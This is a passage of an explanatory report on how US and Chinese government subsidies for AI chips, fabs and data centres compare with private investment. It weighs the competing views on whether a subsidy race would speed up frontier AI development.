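# Subsidies for AI chips and data centres in the US and China: would a race speed up AI development?

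## How chips and data centres feed AI, and what counts as a subsidy

AI models such as those behind ChatGPT run on specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in data centres. The US and Chinese governments both help to pay for chip factories and data centres. They are in a subsidy race if each raises its support because the other has done so. Such a race might bring more capable AI sooner, or it might do little more than determine which country the factories are built in. Judging which is more likely requires some knowledge of how funding leads to more chips and how chips lead to better models.

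Compute is the computing capacity developers use to train, test and run AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable models in the world at a given time.

### From a design to a powered building

Making an AI chip starts with designing it, and American companies do much of that work. Nvidia, a Californian firm, holds about 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the most common kind of AI chip, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). Google, Amazon and AMD design competing chips. Across chips of all kinds, the US accounts for 51% of design and 68% of design software and licensed circuit blueprints, but only 10% of manufacturing, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025).

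The designer sends the finished plan to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Machines there project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light and etch it, layer after layer. Current AI chips come from processes the industry labels 3 to 5 nanometres. To work at 5 nanometres or below, a fab needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, according to *The chip landscape*, a survey by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of these machines. China cannot buy them because of export controls, which are rules that forbid the sale of chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to a foreign country or require a licence for it.

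Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. The OECD's capacity figures for September 2025 show a smaller lead for Taiwan: 1.55 million wafers a month, against 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. But the OECD counts every logic process finer than 20 nanometres, including some several generations too old for the best AI chips, so its figures understate Taiwan's lead in making AI chips.

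An AI chip's processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the US make this memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory grew from about half of the component cost of leading AI chips at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. A subsidy only for processor fabs therefore applies to the smaller part of the component cost.

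In packaging, TSMC sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin sheet of silicon, with wiring dense enough to carry data between them. Most of this work happens in Taiwan. TSMC's first fab in Arizona began commercial production in late 2024, but Focus Taiwan reported that in January 2026 the company was still applying for a permit to build an advanced packaging plant there. On existing production lines, the whole sequence is fairly quick. Epoch AI assumes that a fab makes the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before it ships.

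Finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into data centres with cooling, networking and a very large supply of electricity. OpenAI alone was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Large countries such as the United States and China have an advantage at this step because they could absorb large loads more easily. A load of 30 gigawatts would take up about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity and about 90% of Britain's, according to figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

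A few very large companies, called hyperscalers, own and run most cloud and AI data centres. They include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic own little hardware and rent from them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute was in the United States in 2025. Almost all of the processors there depend on Taiwanese fabs and Dutch machines. China is trying to carry out every step at home, with older tools.

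### What developers do with compute

Developers use compute in three ways. In training, they run huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. In experiments, they make many smaller trial runs to find out which methods work before they commit to a large run. In inference, a model in service uses compute for each answer it gives, and models that reason at length before answering need much more.

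AI developers spend a minor share of their research and development compute budget on the final training run that produces a named model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and just under 10% of it went on final training runs, according to Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The share was 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that the companies never released. So giving a developer's researchers more compute mostly lets them try more ideas.

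Developers also need compute for inference, which leaves less for research and training. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Anthropic leaned further towards research, spending about $4.1 billion on developing models and $2.7 billion on running them, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Epoch AI also estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If they use at most half and devote 50% to 60% of their share to research and training, no more than about 30% of the world's AI compute is used directly to develop the next frontier models.

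That 30% is an average, and the next data centre to open could well differ. Inference also helps advance frontier AI indirectly, because it earns revenue that pays for more chips, and because developers use their own models to produce training data and help design the next generation of models. Egan expects this loop to favour whoever has the most compute.

### What counts as a subsidy

In the broad sense, a subsidy is any state support that lowers a firm's cost or risk. It comes in several forms, here with invented examples:

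- A grant: the government pays $1 billion towards a $10 billion fab.
- Tax relief: a state charges no sales tax on the servers in a new data centre.
- A cheap loan: a state bank lends to a chipmaker at 2% when private banks would ask 5%.
- A loan guarantee: the treasury promises to repay a data-centre builder's lenders if the builder cannot.
- A share purchase: a public fund buys stock in a memory maker that private investors think too risky.
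- Cheap power: a province sells electricity to data centres at half the usual industrial price.
- A guaranteed purchase: a ministry commits itself to buying 50,000 domestic AI chips a year.

Trade law is narrower. Under World Trade Organization rules, a subsidy is a financial contribution by a government that confers a benefit, and other members can act against it only if it is specific to one company or a special group of companies, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. They usually couldn't act against a tax rule open to every business. The broad sense is more useful for studying the pace of AI, since a general tax rule can still make a data centre cheaper.

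Full expensing, also called 100% bonus depreciation, lets a firm deduct the whole cost of equipment in the first year. A company that buys $100 million of servers and pays tax at 21% would save $4.2 million in tax each year if it spread the deduction evenly over five years. With full expensing, it saves the whole $21 million at once. The total is the same, so the company gains only from having the money earlier, which is worth about $3 million if it discounts future money at 8% a year. A tax break with a large headline figure can therefore have a modest effect on a project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life, and put the value of upfront depreciation at $61 million.

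American manufacturers get state support mainly through tax concessions, while Chinese manufacturers get grants and, above all, below-market loans from state-linked banks, according to the OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026). The OECD database does not yet count the shares that some governments buy in chip firms. The two countries' totals are hard to compare because a tax deduction, a below-market loan and a shareholding cost the state very different amounts per dollar announced.

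Whether the support goes to a fab or a data centre matters more for the pace of AI. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output. A new manufacturing process takes five to seven years to go from development to volume production, he said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TrendForce reported that Wei expected TSMC's planned 2026 investment to add little to output that year and only marginally to output in 2027. A grant for a new fab today is therefore unlikely to increase chip output much until about 2030.

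Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a data centre in the United States takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips, and that OpenAI opened the first phase of its site at Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. But the chips come from fabs that already exist. When those fabs are at full capacity, a subsidy for data centres mainly changes who gets the chips. It can increase the number made only after a delay, by raising expected orders, because TSMC plans its capacity around what its customers, and the hyperscalers they supply, expect to buy.

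### A chain of five links

For a subsidy race to speed up frontier AI, five things have to happen:

1. One government subsidises chips or data centres.
2. The other government responds with more support of its own.
3. Investment rises that would not have happened anyway.
4. The money becomes working compute.
5. The compute speeds up frontier AI.

Subsidies can lose some of their effect at each step between the money and AI research, and these losses multiply. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments subsidise $100 billion of investment. If firms would have made 80% of it anyway, only $20 billion is new. If shortages of memory or electricity mean that half of the new money only bids up prices, the rest buys $10 billion worth of extra compute. If 30% of that goes to frontier research, researchers get $3 billion worth. An enormous programme could therefore have a small effect on AI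 even if no single step fails completely.

How much of the money goes into higher prices depends on supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in the price of memory increases output by 5%.

If Washington spends more and Beijing does not react, there is no race, but the American money could still speed up AI. If the investment would have happened anyway, or the chips cannot be made, subsidies do little to speed up AI, whether they come from one country or from two in a race.

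Two measures show how much subsidised investment would not have happened without the subsidy. Local additionality is the share that would not otherwise have been made in the same place, and global additionality is the share that would not otherwise have been made anywhere. For example, a government might subsidise ten plants of equal size. Without the subsidy, firms would have built three of them in the same place, five in another country and two nowhere. Local additionality is then 70%, because five plants moved and two are new, while global additionality is 20%. If the subsidy was $1 billion per plant, the government paid about $1.4 billion for each plant its territory gained and $5 billion for each plant the world gained.

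A finance minister can truthfully report the 70%, but only the 20% adds to the total supply of chips. Moving a plant can also delay its output. An executive of Exyte, a firm that builds fabs, put the time from design and permits to first production at 38 months in the United States, against about 20 for a very large fab in Taiwan, according to Semiconductor Digest. If the five relocated plants moved from Taiwan to America on those schedules, their output would arrive a year and a half later. The subsidy would then slow the supply of chips before the two new plants began to raise it.

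The answer matters for two reasons. First, if subsidies do bring frontier AI forward, researchers have less time to learn how to make such systems safe, and legislators have less time to write rules for them. Second, subsidies can shift the balance of power, and for that the five plants that only moved count as much as new ones. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to gain ground relative to China, and say explicitly that the overall build-out does not need to be faster. For that aim, a subsidy with high local and low global additionality is close to ideal, as long as the rival government does not respond with its own.

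## What the two governments now pay for

The US government supports chip factories mainly through grants and tax credits, and data centres mainly through lower taxes. China's best-known programme is a national fund that buys shares in chip companies. Its government is also building a national network of data centres, which became one of its infrastructure priorities in April 2026. In both countries, the announced amounts are much larger than the amounts known to have reached companies. Even the announced amounts are small compared with private spending. Four American technology companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, which is more than the total for any of these programmes.

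### American grants and share purchases

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Department of Commerce $39 billion to attract chip factories to the United States and $11 billion for research. By mid-July 2026 the department had awarded about $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It had paid out only $13.1 billion by April, largely because it pays in instalments, each time a company proves that it has finished a stage such as putting up a building, installing machines or reaching a minimum output. Companies had met every deadline tied to a payment, though some were behind their original schedules.

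Only part of this money goes to chips for AI. Of the 49 projects, 33 make chips, ranging from the most advanced processors to much older types. The nine projects that Commerce added between August 2025 and July 2026 have little to do with compute. USA Rare Earth received the most, a $277 million grant and a $1.3 billion loan, for mining, metals and magnets. Bosch received $225 million to make power chips from silicon carbide.

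Under the Trump administration, the Commerce Department has also begun to ask for shares in return for its money. USA Rare Earth gave it shares worth $277 million, the same amount as its grant, and warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price) worth about $302 million in return for its loan. If those valuations are right, the grant was in effect a purchase of stock. The company still gains if private investors would not have paid as much.

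In the largest case, the government took a 10% stake in Intel in August 2025 for roughly $11 billion in subsidies (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). Senator Todd Young, who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, objected that the Act was never meant to let the government take a major stake in a company. GAO found that, as part of the deal, Commerce dropped every milestone Intel had not yet reached. Intel's six projects now count as complete once it has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, the full amount of its award. Intel therefore no longer has to finish a fab to earn the money, and the government has less power to make it build. Intel's Ohio fabs, first planned to open in 2025, have slipped to 2030 or 2031 (Martín Espejo, 2026, *Subsidising the Chokepoint*).

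Commerce has also redirected research money to individual companies. It first cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for research, including the one for a national semiconductor research centre. On 29 July 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced $874 million for seven companies. GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million to develop optical links that sit next to AI processors, Kepler up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for advanced packaging. The other four would share the remaining $189 million.

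In July the seven companies had signed only letters of intent, and Commerce still had to examine and approve each project. The department will take a minority stake in every company it funds. The choice of projects makes sense because American AI companies depend heavily on Asia for memory and packaging, but the money pays for research and won't add to chip output soon. In October the government offered up to $389 million more to four firms for research on power chips, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

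### American tax relief and loans

A company that builds a chip plant in the United States can also claim a tax credit, which cuts its tax bill by a share of the investment. Congress raised that share from 25% to 35% in the July 2025 tax law, for plants that enter service from 2026. A company that spends $10 billion on qualifying buildings and machines now gets a $3.5 billion credit, and can take it in cash if it owes too little tax to use it.

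The credit has no fixed budget, so its cost depends on how much companies build. At the 35% rate, credits on about $91 billion of qualifying investment would cost the Treasury as much as all the CHIPS grants awarded by July 2026. But a plant qualifies only if construction starts by the end of 2026, a deadline the 2025 law left unchanged.

The credit is for plants that make chips or chipmaking machines, so data centres do not qualify. Their main federal benefit is full expensing, which Congress made permanent in the same 2025 law.

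In the summer of 2026, two Democratic senators proposed taking full expensing away from AI data centres. In July Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill to deny it to any data centre that uses at least 20% of its capacity for AI, unless the building has a high rating for energy and environmental efficiency. In August Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, published a white paper that went further. It proposed denying new data centres full expensing, as well as tax breaks for property trusts and for investment in poorer areas, and taxing data-centre operators' revenue at a low single-digit percentage. As of August, neither proposal was law, and both senators were in the minority party.

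Warner's bill led to an estimate of what the tax relief costs. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours full expensing, estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion between 2027 and 2036. The Treasury would collect $6.9 billion more in 2027, but the gain would shrink each year after 2030 and become a loss of $1.1 billion by 2036. By then, data-centre owners would still be deducting the cost of equipment that they could have deducted years earlier under full expensing. Most of the $29.9 billion is therefore tax that the Treasury would otherwise collect later.

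The estimate is also uncertain. Lautz and colleagues assumed that the bill would affect $65 billion of investment in 2027, and their results ranged from $17.5 billion to about $47 billion depending on how many data centres the bill covered. Warner's bill does not specify how to measure the 20%. The $65 billion is less than a tenth of what the four largest spenders expect to invest in 2026. Although that total includes buildings, foreign sites and non-AI equipment, the relief could easily cost more than the central estimate.

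Many states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In a state with a 6% sales tax, a company that buys $100 million of servers saves $6 million. That is about twice what full expensing was worth on the same servers in the earlier example, and the company never has to pay it back. Virginia, which has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, gave up close to $1 billion in revenue this way in its 2023 fiscal year.

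Federal loans support the grid that data centres depend on. In July 2026 the Energy Department approved a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). The borrower has to repay the loan, so the subsidy is only the interest it saves. If the government charged one percentage point less than a bank, for example, the saving would start at about $33 million a year. Only part of that saving helps AI, because new power lines also serve homes and other industries.

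### China's chip fund and computing network

China set up its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, in 2014 with 138.7 billion yuan. It added a second phase of 204.1 billion yuan in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024. Martín Espejo put the total at about 687 billion yuan, or $98 billion. That is how much the fund's backers committed, and it doesn't show how much has reached chip companies. The fund also buys shares, which it can later sell, perhaps at a profit. The $98 billion is therefore not directly comparable with the US figure of $31.7 billion.

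China's newer programme is for data centres. In 2022 the government launched a project to shift demand for computing from eastern China to the west, and several ministries later called for a single national computing network, according to Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026). In April 2026 China's leaders made that network one of six infrastructure priorities, alongside networks for water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and freight. The computing network is meant to link data centres across the country so that a company in Shanghai, for example, can use spare capacity in the west.

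In June, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on the network over five years. According to the summary in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, was leading the work. Under the draft, two state telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of the sites, and the network would be linked up by 2028. Chinese suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the AI chips.

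It is unclear whether Beijing has adopted that plan. The network itself is national policy, but the official figures differ from the plan's. On 31 July the commission's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said the network would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, mainly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

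The 4 trillion yuan figure looks less certain in a Chinese report on the same press conference. *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (Liu, 2026) attributes it to an estimate by unnamed institutions and says officials were still working out the details of the plans. Neither report on the press conference mentions a budget of 2 trillion yuan or an 80% rule, and neither does China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), published in late September. The 2 trillion might be the state-led part of the 4 trillion, or the commission might have changed the plan since June.

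The 4 trillion yuan is a forecast of investment from all sources, so it should not count as a subsidy. Hou Yu, an official at a state engineering consultancy, expected companies to provide more than 70% of investment in the network over the five years, according to Xinhua's *算力网如何迈向价值释放新阶段？* (2026). If that share applied to the 4 trillion yuan, governments and other investors would provide at most 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $35 billion a year. Even this is a poor measure of state support, because China Mobile and China Telecom are state-owned and presumably count as companies.

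Hou also cited a market estimate that investment in computing infrastructure would be just over 400 billion yuan ($59 billion) in 2026. If both forecasts cover the same things, investment would have to average about 900 billion yuan a year over the following four years to reach 4 trillion, more than double the 2026 level.

Some of the network already exists. Liu reported that a centre in Zhengzhou was running 60,000 Chinese-made AI chips. China Daily reported that national AI computing capacity, as measured by the government, was 177% higher in June 2026 than a year earlier. These figures do not show how much of the growth came from state money.

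Local governments help in smaller ways. Several cities give companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting compute. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $85 million) for these in 2025. The vouchers go to users, so they mainly help young AI companies afford capacity and help data centres fill empty servers. Hou also listed subsidies for green electricity and for investment in buildings and equipment, but gave no amounts.

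It is harder to tell whether cheap power is a subsidy. Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan, or 5 US cents, per kilowatt-hour. The region has plenty of wind and sun, and a climate cold enough to cool servers without much machinery for nearly ten months a year, so the low price may not reflect a subsidy. A 100-megawatt data centre at full load uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so each 0.1 yuan that a government takes off the price per kilowatt-hour saves it about 88 million yuan, or $13 million, a year. That is modest for a site that would cost about $10 billion over its life in the United States.

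### Why Chinese support is becoming harder to count

China's government increasingly gets others to pay for its industrial policy. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, found that local governments' budgets tightened after about 2021, leaving less money for direct subsidies. Beijing has since relied more on state investment funds, targeted credit, tax incentives and rules on what companies must buy. Only some of the 18 policy instruments the study identifies are paid for from the public budget.

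The 80% rule in the draft data-centre plan is an example of a mandate. Suppose China Telecom needs computing equipment that would cost 10 billion yuan with American chips, and that Chinese equipment with the same capacity costs 30% more. If it has to buy 80% of that capacity from Chinese suppliers, its bill rises to 12.4 billion yuan. Huawei and other Chinese firms gain 10.4 billion yuan of sales, some of which they would otherwise have lost. China Telecom's owners and customers bear the extra 2.4 billion, and the finance ministry records no subsidy.

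Cheap credit works similarly. The state bank gives up interest, and an outsider can measure how much only by estimating what a private bank would have charged. The cost may show up years later as bad loans, or it may never show up.

Counting only budget spending tends to understate China's support, while adding up the announced totals of investment funds overstates it. Governments' commitments to these funds have grown enormously since 2014, but DiPippo and colleagues also found corruption, a preference for quick returns and rules that confine a fund's investments to its own region. Some of the capital never reaches a promising chip company. Because grants are only part of China's support, a fall in grants would not prove that Beijing had reduced its support overall.

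Public information on American support also has gaps, such as state tax deals and the value of the government's shares. But most of the support goes through published awards and tax laws, whose costs outsiders can estimate.

### Why the amounts should not be added together

Adding up all these programmes would be misleading even if the records were perfect, because a company can keep a grant but has to repay a loan, and full expensing only postpones a tax bill. The table shows how much difference this makes, using invented examples that each have a headline amount of $10 billion and discounting future money at 8% a year.

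| Support with a headline of $10 billion | Terms | Rough value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The company keeps the money | $10 billion |
| Tax credit | 35% of a $10 billion plant | $3.5 billion |
| Cheap loan | Ten years, 2 percentage points below the market rate | $1.3 billion |
| Full expensing | $10 billion of servers, deducted at once instead of over five years | $0.3 billion |
| Share purchase | The government pays the market price | About zero |

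Together, these would make a $50 billion programme worth about $15 billion. The values depend on the company's situation. A share purchase could be worth a great deal to a firm that no private investor will fund, and a loan is worth more to a company that banks consider risky. Cash can be worth more than its value in the table to a company that is short of it.

The amounts also cover different periods. The Big Fund's $98 billion comes from three rounds over ten years, while the 4 trillion yuan is a forecast for the five years to 2030. Commerce made its CHIPS awards in less than four years, but will pay some of them much later.

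One way around the problem is to count policies instead of money. Martín Espejo found that 85% of China's subsidy measures between 2009 and 2016 were for strategic technologies such as chips and batteries, compared with 33% in the United States. By 2025–26 the shares were 98% and 76%. This is good evidence that American priorities have moved closer to China's, but weak evidence about scale, because Powerex's $3 million award for packaging power chips would count as much as Intel's $7.865 billion.

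### How public support compares with private spending

The best comparison for this government support is what technology companies spend themselves. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to an analyst's tally of their October forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January their forecasts totalled about $640 billion.

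| Company | Expected investment in 2026, as of October |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft had lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

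The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September. At that rate, it takes them two weeks to spend as much as all the CHIPS grants awarded so far, and less than six days to spend as much as the grants actually paid by April. They would spend the equivalent of the Big Fund's capital from all three phases in about six weeks. China's draft data-centre plan would average $59 billion a year, which they spend in under four weeks.

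The companies' total includes spending outside the United States and on things other than AI. For example, only $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon invested in the third quarter went to its cloud business. But the total leaves out every other company that builds AI data centres in the United States. The companies in the total also buy chips instead of building fabs, so their budgets give a sense of scale but don't show how much a grant matters to a chipmaker.

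Public money could make a large difference to how much compute China builds, while no American programme comes close to the size of the private build-out it supports. If the estimate of just over 400 billion yuan is right, all investors together will put about $59 billion into Chinese computing infrastructure in 2026, roughly a twelfth of what the four American companies plan to spend. The draft plan would also average 400 billion yuan a year, so it would roughly double China's spending if it were adopted and the money came on top of existing investment. The official forecast of 4 trillion yuan, which includes private money, averages $118 billion a year, about a sixth of the four companies' total.

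That build-out is starting to strain even the largest companies. The cash left over after investment at the four firms fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September, from $209 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. But Fitzgerald thinks they will probably invest a combined $1 trillion in 2027. If they have to borrow more of it, cheap loans and tax deferrals could matter more to them than when they could pay for everything out of profits.

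## Four views of what a subsidy race would do

A subsidy race between the United States and China might bring better AI models sooner, which some people want and others dread. Some researchers expect it mainly to change where data centres and fabs are built. Critics of industrial policy think it would waste money and might even slow AI development. Others deny that the two governments are in such a race. These views rely on different assumptions about how a subsidy leads to a better model, so evidence can undermine one view without affecting another.

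### Subsidies speed up AI

The companies that would receive the money make this case most directly. In October 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House to extend the 35% tax credit for chip plants to AI servers, data centres and grid equipment. He wrote that a wider credit would "unlock private capital" and speed up the American build-out, according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI wants a bigger slice of Chips Act*.

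Suppose a company is considering a $10 billion data centre that would earn $8 billion in today's money over its life, after running costs. The company would lose $2 billion, so it doesn't build. A 35% credit cuts the cost to $6.5 billion. The project would now make $1.5 billion, so the company builds a data centre that it would not have built without the subsidy.

Such a credit would be far larger than any current American programme. If it covered half of the investment that the four biggest spenders expect to make in 2026, the Treasury would give up about $126 billion a year, four times all the CHIPS grants awarded by July.

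The political argument for spending so much is rivalry with China. OpenAI (2025) warned of an "Electron Gap" with China, which added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to a third of total US capacity. Lehane's letter also called for federal financial support beyond tax credits to counter China, according to Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid*.

National security writers give a broader reason. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, say that the United States and China are investing more and more because AI could greatly increase a state's power. An official who believes this may accept a $2 billion loss on a data centre to reduce the risk of falling behind a military rival.

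Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, think this is already happening. They argue that countries are adding computing capacity before they have a clear use for it, and that calls for each nation to control its own AI make this worse. Their examples include an $8 billion Chinese state fund for AI and a €20 billion European plan for large data centres. These examples show that several governments are spending at the same time, but not that any of them is spending in response to another.

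Others agree that a race would speed up AI, and fear it for that reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) is about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach AGI first.

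Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in that approach. The United States might lose the race. Either side might start a war if it feared the other was about to win. And people might lose control of systems much more intelligent than they are, because a government or company in a hurry has less time for safety work and more reason to resist rules that require it. They don't think China is determined to race yet, but they worry that the United States could provoke it into racing.

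At its peak, the Apollo programme brought NASA's budget to about 0.8% of American GDP. The same share today would be $244 billion a year. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* estimates that a government spending that much each year for three years could pay for a training run thousands of times larger than the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A run of that size would then happen about two years earlier than otherwise expected.

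The estimate assumes that one project could devote its chips to a single huge training run, but OpenAI used less than a tenth of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. Private spending has also grown so much that four companies expect to invest about as much in 2026 alone as three years at the Apollo level would cost ($732 billion). Adding one year at that level, or $244 billion, would raise their combined budget by about a third, which is a large increase but a much smaller change than a national project starting from nothing.

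In China the state accounts for more of the spending. In *Full Stack*, a RAND report on China's AI policy, Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025) expect state support to speed up the country's progress, particularly by paying for research, talent, compute and applications. They credit private Chinese companies with most of the growth so far, and expect China to remain at least a close second to the United States.

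Subsidies could speed up AI progress in China without speeding it up at the frontier. Suppose the best American model reaches some level of ability in January and the best Chinese model reaches it in September. If subsidies bring the Chinese model forward to May, China gains four months, but the world still first sees that ability in January. To bring the January date forward, Chinese developers would have to overtake the American ones, publish methods that the Americans then use, or alarm the Americans into working faster. *Full Stack* is therefore good evidence that Chinese subsidies help China, but only indirect evidence that they speed up frontier AI.

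The claim that a race speeds up frontier AI holds only if all five links hold. OpenAI's case for a tax credit does not depend on the second link, because the credit would cut the company's costs whatever the Chinese government did.

### Subsidies mainly move capacity

On this view, the amount of compute the world builds depends on how much customers will pay for AI. Governments can influence where companies build it, but have little effect on the total.

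The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues provides the best numerical case. If a data centre's revenue rises by 5%, its lifetime value rises by about 8.5%, because most of the extra revenue is profit. A data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the best location among the ten countries they studied, was worth only 3.5% more than one in the United States, even before accounting for the war with Iran. Strong demand is therefore worth more to a builder than the best choice of country.

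Governments also have little influence over most of the cost. Computing equipment accounts for about 80% of the capital spending on a current AI data centre, according to Bank of America research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, and this equipment costs much the same everywhere. They conclude that a subsidy has to be very large to make much difference, and that governments should hesitate to subsidise projects that already have plenty of money.

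A builder wants speed from a government more than anything else. In the model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre $543 million, while losing the usual state tax breaks costs it $338 million. A company would do better to pay twice the normal American electricity price than to open a year late.

Some politicians have reached the same conclusion by watching companies choose sites. Georgia state senator Chuck Hufstetler thinks companies don't need the state's tax breaks for data centres. "It's more important to them that they're built first versus the cost," he said in TIME's *Why Tax Breaks for Data Centers Could Backfire on States*. Georgia's legislature voted to suspend the tax breaks for two years, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill, saying it would harm investment plans.

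The size of the tax breaks supports Hufstetler's point for the largest sites. In American counties with hyperscale data centres, state incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. Site Selection's *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* describes the hyperscale projects as "largely investments that would have happened anyway". Brookings' figure is 62% for counties with colocation centres, which rent space to many smaller customers, so subsidies may matter much more there.

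Even small tax breaks can move capacity, because companies often choose between places that are almost equally good. The $338 million in state tax breaks is about 3.4% of the value of the data centre in the model, nearly as much as the Emirates' whole advantage over the United States. That could easily decide which of two American states a company chooses if it could get power equally soon in both. The economist Timothy Bartik has estimated that incentives decide between 2% and 25% of companies' location choices, TIME reported.

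A bigger subsidy, such as India's 20-year tax holiday for data-centre operators, could roughly make up for a one-year delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the tax holiday could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars.

American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes how local governments in China also compete for AI companies. Local officials win promotion by producing visible results in industries that Beijing favours, so many local governments offer vouchers that typically cover 30% to 60% of the cost of renting compute. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou, where the AI developer DeepSeek is based, has offered up to $1.1 million. Vouchers can increase total demand for compute a little, because a young company may rent more when it pays only half the price. But when cities offer larger vouchers,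 much of the extra money goes to attracting companies that would otherwise have gone to another Chinese city.

American states also bid against one another. More than two dozen have subsidy programmes for data centres, and some of their tax exemptions last as long as 40 years, according to Good Jobs First's *Shutting Down Data Center Subsidies*. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* says that China's contest has no American equivalent, which is true of the vouchers and of the way Beijing's priorities set off the bidding. But both countries can have costly subsidy contests inside their own borders even if neither national government reacts to the other.

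People who hold this view can accept every link except the third, because they think companies would have made most of the investment somewhere anyway. Subsidies can then bring a lot of extra investment to the country that offers them while adding almost none worldwide, and a race would change the balance of power between the two countries without bringing frontier AI much closer.

### Subsidies waste money or slow AI down

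The simplest complaint is that subsidies would cost taxpayers money without speeding up AI, because companies would make the same investments without them. Good Jobs First, which campaigns against wasteful corporate subsidies, argues that an incentive is wasteful if it pays a company to do what it would do anyway.

A second complaint is that the public would share the risk while the companies kept most of the profit. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*, a commentary on Lehane's request, called the plan "venture capital-backed central planning". If demand for AI disappoints, the public will have helped to pay for data centres that nobody needs.

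US government spending to compete in AI has failed before. In the 1980s the Reagan administration set up the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The government spent $1 billion on the programme, which did not meet even its own goals, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025).

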